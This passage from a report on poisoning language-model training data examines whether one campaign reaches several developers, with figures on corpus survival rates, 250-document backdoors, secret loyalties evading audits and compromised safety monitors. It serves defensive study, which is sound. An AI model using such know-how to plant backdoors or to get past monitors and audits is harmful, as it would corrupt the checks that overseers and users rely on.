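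Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, likewise suggest that the US government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that employees can have the models check each other's work. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) covers only the risk within a single company that a loyal model would tamper with its successors until all of the company's systems had the same loyalty.

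These accounts mostly concern an attacker who gets inside a company, and there is a strong case for buying from several companies to guard against such a person. But poisoned web text could reach several companies, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoning pretraining data requires no inside access. They call it a "spray and pray" operation, however, because the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect, and they doubt that anything so indirect could produce a sophisticated loyalty. Shared data is therefore a more plausible way to spread a crude backdoor or bias than to make several companies' models scheme for the same person.

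### Poison that affects the checker too

Poisoned pretraining data might still make it easier to train a loyalty into a model later. According to an argument from 2026, text about an actor, and about how a loyal agent would behave, could teach the model ideas that are harmless by themselves. An attacker who then poisoned the post-training data would need fewer and less suspicious examples. The same pretraining data could also make a company's safety classifiers, the models that screen inputs and outputs for danger, easier to corrupt, because many developers make them by fine-tuning the same base model that underlies the product.

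This argument was offered as a concern to investigate. It leaves open how much of what the base model learned survives in a fine-tuned monitor, and whether an attacker could exploit it. An attacker targeting several developers would face a further obstacle. Web text might prime all of their models at once, but most post-training data is private, so the attacker would usually need an insider at each company to complete the attack.

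Within a single company, though, the shared base model is a reason not to count the classifier as an independent check. The company could instead build its classifiers on another developer's base model, which would help as long as that developer's corpus did not contain the same text.

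## The view that difference between models must be measured

The first two views disagree about how much protection another developer's model adds. A third view is that only differences relevant to the feared failure give any protection, so people should measure those differences before relying on them. Counting developers cannot determine how much protection a second model adds, because two companies' models can differ in price, tone and test scores and still approve the same insecure code.

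### Response diversity

This view borrows an idea from ecology. Several species often do the same job in an ecosystem. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* defines such species as having response diversity if they react differently to changes in their surroundings. Suppose five species of bee pollinate an orchard. If a cold spring kills two, the other three may make up for the loss. If it kills all five, the orchard is no safer with five species than with one. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* describes groups whose members have similar traits and respond alike as having low resilience.

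Response diversity depends on the shock. Five species that all die of cold might react differently to a new parasite. Likewise, two models might get different sums wrong and still repeat the same popular myth.

How much response diversity helps also depends on how the species interact, according to *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*. Similarly, if AI reviewers see each other's verdicts and tend to go along with them, it probably matters less that they would have disagreed on their own.

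*Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, recommends human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with "meaningfully different training lineages". A model's lineage is the data, base model and training methods that went into it. The paper also suggests treating unanimous agreement on an unfamiliar question as a possible warning sign.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the source of this advice, suggests measuring how much models' outputs differ, but cautions that such measures can mislead. Two models may put the same idea in different words and look more diverse than they are, or use similar words for different reasoning. Researchers therefore have to find out which kinds of measured difference correlate with fewer shared mistakes.

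### Measuring difference by compression

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether differences between models' responses to open-ended prompts predicted which models would give the same wrong answers on benchmarks. They gave 100 prompts to 38 models from 20 providers and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. The benchmarks came from ten unrelated families and covered subjects such as mathematics, science and common misconceptions.

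One kind of difference was in meaning, which they measured with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other was compression distance. A compressor shortens a file by exploiting its patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined end to end, then

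distance(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 640 bytes together, the distance between them is (640 − 400)/500 = 0.48, and if they compress to 830 bytes, it is 0.86. The study's average distances between pairs of models ranged from about 0.48 to 0.86.

Two responses can also come out close for dull reasons, such as having similar lengths or using the same characters. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response at random, 20 times over, and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys their order, so any closeness that remains cannot come from how the models put sentences together. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line that predicted the real distance from the shuffled one, and kept the part that the line did not explain:

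score = average over prompts of [real distance − (α + β × shuffled distance)],

where α and β are the line's intercept and slope. A positive score means that two models' responses are further apart than their length and characters would predict.

This control was essential. Pairs with a larger shuffled distance shared more wrong answers, and the same was weakly true of pairs with a larger raw compression distance. Choosing models by raw distance would therefore have led to slightly more shared errors. Only the score was related to shared errors in the expected direction.

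### Correcting for chance

Each model attempted every benchmark question five times. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou matched every attempt by one with every attempt by the other, and calculated

A = (matches with the same wrong answer) / (matches with at least one wrong answer).

Some agreement is to be expected, since weak models are often wrong at the same time and some wrong answers are tempting. If the two models are wrong at rates p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

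E = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

where h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide, estimated from the other 36 models. The corrected figure is κ = (A − E)/(1 − E), which is 0 at chance and 1 if the pair always give the same wrong answer whenever either is wrong. For example, if both models are wrong 20% of the time and h is 0.5, then E is about 0.056, and an observed agreement of 0.2 gives a κ of about 0.15.

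Estimating h from other models is sensible for comparing pairs, but it discounts some of the agreement that comes from shared training data. If all 38 models had learned the same myth from the web, h would be high for questions about that myth, and the correction would treat much of their agreement as chance.

### What the score predicted

Models with higher scores shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for the accuracy of the two models, the gap between them, and how much their responses differed in meaning. The partial correlation, on a scale from −1 to +1, was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative for all ten benchmark families.

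Difference in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the score was held fixed. With the embedding model that Tieman and Markou mainly used, it predicted more. They repeated the analysis with two stronger embedding models, which weakened both results:

| Embedding model | Score, with meaning held fixed | Difference in meaning, with score held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (main analysis) | −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) | +0.160 (+0.074 to +0.246) |
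| text-embedding-3-small | −0.128 (−0.207 to −0.048) | +0.054 (+0.007 to +0.102) |
| Qwen3-Embedding | −0.106 (−0.199 to −0.013) | +0.024 (−0.056 to +0.104) |

These effects are small. Squaring −0.216 gives about 0.05, so the score accounts for roughly a twentieth of the variation in shared errors that the other factors leave unexplained. Using gzip, a common compression program, instead of the original compressor shrank the main estimate to −0.070, with an interval that included zero. But three alternative versions of the score gave negative estimates with every compressor and embedding model, so the association is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

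Even the most different pairs were more alike than chance would predict. Before any adjustment for accuracy or meaning, κ averaged 0.086 among the fifth of pairs with the highest scores, about half the average of 0.167 among the fifth with the lowest. Tieman and Markou suggest that the effect is modest partly because the 20 providers offered little diversity to exploit. They guess that developers' data, architectures and methods have converged, and that some models may have learned from others' outputs, but they did not test this.

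### Choosing five models to vote

A company might use such a score to decide which models to combine. Tieman and Markou considered all 501,942 ways to choose five of the 38 models and picked the 200 most diverse groups by their score. They compared these with groups of similarly accurate models. Each group decided by majority vote, giving an answer only if at least three members agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct ones, while the comparison groups gave 12.7 wrong answers and 71.6 correct ones.

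Selection therefore removed about one wrong answer in ten. Much of the gain came from one very hard benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong answers fell by 4.3 per 100. Across the other nine families, they fell by an average of about 0.9 per 100.

The benefit was smaller for arrangements in which any one reviewer can block a bad decision. The number of questions that all five members got wrong was only 0.39 per 100 lower in the diverse groups than in the comparison groups. The best single member of a diverse group, chosen on a separate set of questions, answered 84.7 per 100 correctly, which was more than the vote did. The vote produced fewer wrong answers than that member, but mainly because it left about 16 questions per 100 unanswered, which helps only if a person can deal with those.

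All of this concerns wrong answers to benchmark questions. Tieman and Markou did not study agents that use tools and exchange messages, which they left to future work. Nobody has shown that models with high scores also differ in whether they sabotage code or hide information from their overseers.

### Faults that ordinary behaviour does not reveal

A backdoor is a harder problem for this approach than a small effect size. Suppose one poisoned text gave two developers' models the same backdoor, and none of the 100 prompts contains the trigger. If the backdoor leaves ordinary responses unchanged, it won't affect the two models' score or any other measure computed from those responses. Adding prompts doesn't help unless one of them contains the trigger. A company could pick the two models with the highest score on the market and still get the same backdoor in both.

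*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when a certain short phrase is present. The poisoned model follows nearly every wrong suggestion when it sees the phrase, but its accuracy otherwise stays at about 88%, the same as before the poisoning. An attacker has good reason to leave ordinary answers intact, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) defines a successful backdoor partly by whether it preserves normal behaviour on ordinary inputs.

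Behavioural tests can also miss planted dispositions that are less mechanical than a backdoor. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who did not know whom a model secretly favoured failed to detect the loyalty, but checking the model's training data revealed poisoned examples.

Behavioural measures are more promising for unintended dispositions, which nobody has tried to conceal. If two models both tend to write insecure code, testers can give them the same programming tasks and count how often both make the same mistake. The Gradient Institute's report recommends this kind of test for a group of fraud-detecting agents. Testers would give all the agents the same new types of fraud and check whether they miss the same ones. Such tests measure the relevant difference directly, but only for faults that someone has thought to test for.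 An unintended disposition that appears only in rare situations is nearly as hard to catch this way as a backdoor.

### Checking lineage instead

Where behaviour reveals nothing, a company could check the models' lineage. If a poisoned page is in only one developer's corpus, and neither model learned from the other, that page cannot have given both models a backdoor. Checkers can establish this without knowing the trigger. Comparing the two corpora is useful even if checkers don't know which pages are poisoned, because the fewer documents the corpora share, the fewer could have affected both models.

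Guessing a model's lineage from its outputs is no substitute. Tieman and Markou tried PhyloLM, an existing method that compares the first four characters of models' responses, on 30 of their models. It did not predict shared wrong answers. However, PhyloLM was designed for models that continue raw text, and they could run it only on chat responses. Like any other behavioural measure, it would also miss a backdoor.

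Checking whether models differ starts with records of their training data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers log the source of each part of the pretraining corpus, how they collected, filtered and deduplicated it, and which version of the dataset they trained on. The public summaries that European law requires are far less detailed. They omit version numbers, which matter because a poisoned page might be in one version of Common Crawl and absent from the next.

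The checker also needs some assurance that the records are true. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) points out that a developer could falsify them. It proposes that developers give an auditor the training data, the code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so that the auditor can test whether that data would have produced that model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object that such tests are probabilistic and could miss a backdoor, because an attacker can plant one with only a few documents.

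Rerunning the training doesn't settle the matter either, because computers round after each addition. This means (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. Even a rerun on the same data therefore gives a slightly different model, and an auditor cannot tell whether rounding or an undisclosed document caused the difference. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every operation, so that anyone can replay a single step of training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so they propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. Their model has about 1.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and they released all of its pretraining data. They adapted their training recipe from the Allen Institute's OLMo models, so the models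 whose lineage outsiders can check best so far may also be fairly closely related.

Without a developer's cooperation, outsiders can answer only narrower questions:

- **Did the model train on a particular document?** *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests that need the probability the model gives to each token, and a document to ask about. They could help once someone has found a suspicious page, but not with finding it.
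- **Did two models start from the same base?** *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, to see whether they came from separate random starting points. Two models trained separately on identical files would count as independent, so this test can rule out a shared base model but not shared data.
- **Does one model derive from another?** *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests this from outputs, but the tester needs the original model's training data in the order it was used. Since developers may not want to disclose that, the proposal is that they release part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

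An auditor with confidential access to two developers' training corpora could learn much more by comparing them directly, and could report only how much they overlap. Even a complete comparison would not show whether both models had learned a hidden behaviour, because two models can train on the same poisoned page and only one of them learn it.

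## Whether one poisoning campaign can reach several developers

To plant the same disposition in several developers' models, one campaign must first get its text into each developer's training data. Early research on this studied published datasets that many organisations download from the same place.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image datasets. Three contained photographs of faces, and seven paired images from the web with captions. The datasets' makers distributed lists of web addresses and left users to download the images, so the images could change after the list came out, and anyone could buy control of some of the addresses. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M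 or COYO-700M, which is enough for some known attacks. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

Anyone who downloaded a dataset after such a purchase would have received the altered images, whichever company they worked for. Carlini and colleagues found a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it for everyone who trains on that copy. The researchers notified the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now let users check that an image is the one originally listed. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

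This weakness matters most when developers train on the same files. The leading developers mostly filter web text themselves, so a campaign against several of them has to get through each one's curation pipeline.

### How often a planted comment gets into a corpus

The 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues give for a comment planted on a random page, using Dolma 3's pipeline, is the product of three probabilities:

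P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page survives the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 Common Crawl release, of which 3.4% had a comment section. For the second, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved copies of those pages with their own passages, which averaged about 38 words. The program that reduces pages to plain text kept 71.9% of the passages. The third figure combines the pass rates of three filters. The simple rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which leaves 5.5% of the pages.

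Hardly any of this loss comes from defences against poison. An English-language corpus excludes pages in other languages whatever their comments contain. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of the pages survived with their original comments, and did not consider the difference from 5.5% significant.

Outsiders can also put text on other people's pages through advertisements, but Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load, so their content is missing from the saved copy and from any corpus made from it. A campaign's chances can therefore depend on a technical detail that nobody chose for security reasons.

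Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a separate test, rewriting removed poison that consisted of nonsense or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived.

The 0.13% estimate may be too high, because some sites with comment sections require an account or block automated posts, and Graf and colleagues did not test live sites. They point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to reach 0.13%. The estimate also covers only one pipeline, which is the most important limitation for developers other than the Allen Institute. Another company's crawler may visit different pages, and its filters may be much stricter or looser about pages with comments.

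### Two developers with different filters

If 0.13% of random pages enter the corpus, an attacker who tried about 192,000 of them would get about 250 in. Souly and colleagues needed roughly that many documents to plant a backdoor in the models they trained.

Suppose a second developer extracts text from the same crawl with the same program. Its filter keeps the same share of pages as the first developer's but chooses them independently. Both developers start with about 4,700 pages whose extracted text contains the poison (192,000 × 0.034 × 0.719). Each filter keeps 5.5% of them, so each corpus contains about 250. Since the second filter keeps 5.5% of the pages that the first one kept, only about 14 poisoned pages are in both corpora.

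| Second developer's filter | Poisoned pages in first corpus | Poisoned pages in second corpus | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same pages as the first | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Keeps as many pages, chosen independently | 250 | 250 | 14 |
| Keeps half as many pages, chosen independently | 250 | 125 | 7 |
| Drops all comments | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Random differences between filters thus change which poisoned pages a developer gets, but not how many. The second developer is also unlikely to avoid the poisoning by luck. If each page passes or fails independently of the others, the chance that fewer than 200 get through is below one in a thousand, and the same holds for each additional developer. Like the bad programming tutorials discussed earlier, a campaign spread over thousands of pages survives almost any random selection.

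An attacker has to create more poisoned pages to get enough of them past a stricter filter. If the second developer's filter keeps half as many pages as the first's, the attacker has to create twice as many to get 250 into the second developer's corpus, and about 500 then end up in the first developer's.

The example also shows a weakness in checking lineage by counting the documents two corpora share. An auditor comparing these two corpora would find only 14 poisoned pages in common and might conclude that the campaign was unlikely to have affected both models. Auditors would also have to look for repeated passages and claims.

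### Excluding a whole class of text

A filter is much more effective if it rejects all the poisoned pages, or all the poisoned passages in them, because of a feature they share. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main text. A developer that stripped comments would get none of the 250, and its model would be a useful check on a model whose developer kept them, at least for poison of this kind. The check works only if the two developers exclude different things. If both drop comments and keep press releases, a campaign that uses press releases can reach both.

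The Latvian company Tilde tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training data for its model of 34 European languages, which was trained partly on FineWeb 2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). Tilde first blocked sites of the kind that European authorities have banned for spreading such propaganda. The remaining Russian text still contained a good deal of it, so Tilde sorted that text into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

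A filter this broad must also have removed honest writing about history and war. It could leave the model with an unintended weakness on those subjects, much as Google's list of obscene words did by removing innocuous pages from C4.

Excluding state media would remove a larger share of the training data in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million articles from state media websites in the FineWeb corpora. These articles make up well under 1% of the English pages but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb 2. More than half of those Uyghur pages come from outlets whose government controls what they publish, so a developer that excluded only these outlets would lose about a tenth of its Uyghur text.

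Blocking websites also misses copies hosted elsewhere. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made largely from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected for distribution. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with those articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official sites would have left most of them in the corpus.

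### The Pravda network in several developers' chatbots

The best-known suspected campaign to influence language models through the web is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. According to The Decoder, one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is one reason to suspect that the network is aimed at machines.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, drew wide attention to the Pravda network in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories it had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. According to Gizmodo, they debunked the claims in 48% and gave no real response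 in 18%. All ten repeated at least some of the claims, and seven cited Pravda articles as sources. The chatbots came from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI, so one campaign appeared to have affected at least six developers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubted this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety measures, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, from Manchester and from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site also included a warning that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation.

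Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic may find only the Pravda article. The researchers therefore see little evidence of "grooming", the term NewsGuard and others use for deliberately seeding the web to influence language models.

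However, someone can create a data void on purpose and then fill it. An organisation that invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia creates a topic that no reliable newspaper has covered, and then supplies the only article on it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their study was also small, and five of its 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. The results are better evidence of how often people would encounter these claims, probably rarely, than of whether anyone is trying to spread them.

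### Retrieval is different from training

Both studies tested chatbots that can search the web, and such a chatbot can get a false claim in two ways. The model may have learned it in training, or the search tool may have fetched it while the chatbot was answering. Only the first could give a model a hidden disposition. A company can fix the second by blocking the offending site from its search results, as DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out, but this does nothing about text learned in pretraining. (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.)

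Alyukov and colleagues' results suggest that search was mostly responsible. Almost all the citations of Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot, which ran largely on OpenAI's models. If those models had learned to rely on Pravda in training, ChatGPT should have cited those sites too, but it hardly ever did.

More recent measurements also concern search. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of the relevant answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between these rates and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

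The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), was a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. It collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. It found that 34.6% of the Russian-language answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions made up most of the rest. The report attributes the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the whole explanation.

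Shared search results can still make one model a less reliable check on another. If two developers' assistants look up the same question and find the same false article, they may agree on the wrong answer. But that agreement disappears when someone turns off search or blocks the site, and it is weak evidence of what the two models learned in training.

### Pravda text in training corpora

There is better evidence that the network's text is reaching the raw material for training. DFRLab counted pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the billions of pages in the archive, but it is a large number of documents for one campaign, and a filter that removed 99% of them would still leave about 400.

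Pravda's articles are only partly comparable to the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. Those documents all taught a model the same response to the same trigger, while Pravda's articles cover many stories, and perhaps only a few support any particular claim.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who has worked on training data for a European language model, reports compiling a list of 306 web domains associated with the network and searching for them in Nemotron, a corpus that Nvidia had already filtered. The part that Nvidia rated high quality contained 21,998 documents from those domains, about 30 per million, and the low-quality part contained 6,920, about 2 per million. This would be worrying if the documents were propaganda, because the quality filter would then seem to favour them.

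Most of the 28,918 matching documents in Nemotron probably weren't hardcore propaganda. Brandizzi put only 2.68% of the documents from these domains in that category in the Common Crawl data he analysed, and the same rate in Nemotron would give about 775 documents. His counts go back to 2013, and about two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Both countries have well-established newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, which may account for much of this. The analysis suggests that some text from the network's domains passes a commercial developer's filters, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

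Nobody has yet shown that a model learned from the Pravda network in pretraining. DFRLab tested for memorised text by giving a model the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. This test works best on a model that has had no further training after pretraining. The largest suitable model available to DFRLab was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published.

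DFRLab could test older propaganda, with mixed results. Llama completed a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Recent News, a site that DFRLab calls "Reliable Russian News" and links to Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, but Llama could not reproduce text from the site. DFRLab also looked at Glassbridge, a network of websites that distribute Chinese state media. Common Crawl had saved many of its pages without their content, for much the same reason that it misses advertisements. Some of the network's press releases were readable, and Llama could complete one almost verbatim.

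DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data, and its evidence supports this for particular RT and Glassbridge texts and one Meta model. The Doppelgänger result shows that even thousands of pages in Common Crawl may leave no detectable trace in a model. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising the wording.

The strongest evidence that a single source has reached more than one leading developer concerns Chinese state media. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of the scripted and selected articles, and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. Three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. Both companies had therefore very probably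 trained on text from the same state source. Waight and colleagues report similar results for newer models.

This was probably not a poisoning campaign, since Waight and colleagues think the influence on models so far has been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote for human readers, on a scale that few attackers could match, and many other sites copied the text. But the result shows that differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's pipelines did not keep out text that was widespread on the web.

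### Measuring several pipelines at once

Researchers could settle much of the question by repeating the test of Graf and colleagues on several pipelines. The tools used to make Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb are public, so one group could run the same doctored pages through all three and report how many each keeps. It should report comments, whole articles and press releases separately, because a pipeline that drops one kind may keep another. If all three pipelines kept about 0.1% of the comments, an attacker could reach all three with little more effort than reaching one, even if each kept different pages. A developer would be well protected only if its pipeline kept almost none of the doctored pages.

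Results for open pipelines might not carry over to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which use their own crawlers and private filters. Those companies could run the same pages through their own pipelines and publish the survival rates without revealing what is in their corpora. They could also count documents from a published list of suspect sites, as Li and colleagues did for state media in FineWeb. Even a rough count of Pravda pages in two leading developers' corpora would be more informative than another test of chatbots with search turned on.

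DFRLab's test for memorised text could cover the Pravda network itself if a large open base model with training data up to 2026 were available. If the test found memorised Pravda text in models from two developers, that would be strong evidence that the campaign had reached both. Finding none would be less informative, because a model can learn a claim from many differently worded articles without being able to recite any of them.

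## Whether the same poison works in models trained differently

Even if a campaign's text gets into several developers' corpora, it affects a model only if the model learns the behaviour and keeps it through post-training. The same poison might therefore work in one model and fail in another because they differ in size, architecture, other training text or post-training. Researchers have tested this mainly in four sets of experiments, pretraining models from scratch on poisoned text. Each set used mainly one training recipe, so the evidence about models from different developers is mostly indirect.

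### What models learn from a small share of poison

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from an early version of Dolma. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main runs. They then fine-tuned the models on example responses and trained them to favour the better of two responses. They tested four attack goals, each in separate models.

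| What the poison was meant to teach | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe replies |
| Favour one product, or believe a false comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

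The one attack that failed did so before post-training, because the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour takes more examples to learn. The gibberish backdoor was the easiest to plant. It survived post-training even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and without the trigger, the poisoned models' replies were as fluent as those of clean models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later replicated the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors, planting both in a single training run.

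### A number of documents instead of a percentage

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the percentage of poisoned training data hardly matters for a simple backdoor. If the attack required a fixed percentage, large models would be hard to poison. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could get past a developer's filters.

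Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, usually 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

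When developers' corpora differ in size, it matters a good deal whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the corpus. Suppose one developer trains on 2 trillion tokens and another on 20 trillion, and 250 poisoned documents get into each corpus. If the percentage mattered, the second model would be a tenth as exposed as the first, but if only the number matters, both learn the backdoor. The second developer may even be worse off in that case, because a larger crawl probably collects more of the poisoning campaign's pages.

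The pattern also held in other models. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They got similar results by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, using 100 times as much clean data made little difference. Models from two developers therefore learned the same kind of backdoor, though from fine-tuning data, which outsiders can rarely access.

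*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, adds some evidence from a much longer pretraining run. The training data deliberately included two harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the triggers worked 99.3% and 99.0% of the time, although they made up only about 0.00005% of the training tokens. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned samples, about a hundred times as many as 250, so this doesn't test whether 250 would have been enough.

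Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, at a rate that depended on how they mixed in the poison. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

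### A preference that fades and a backdoor that strengthens

Two studies from 2026 followed poison through post-training and found opposite effects of model size.

Graf and colleagues planted their brand preferences, which had no trigger, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Besides the two carmakers, they paired Boeing with Airbus and Pfizer with Moderna. They then fine-tuned every model on the same clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. To measure the preference, they wrote pairs of statements that differed only in which company they praised, and counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the statement praising the attacker's chosen company. The table gives the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poison.

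| Parameters | Increase before fine-tuning | Increase after fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the two largest lost most of it during fine-tuning. The poisoned passages were laid out as conversations, a format that a filter could easily detect. When Graf and colleagues removed the conversational labels, the models learned the preference just as well, but the two largest kept essentially none of it after fine-tuning.

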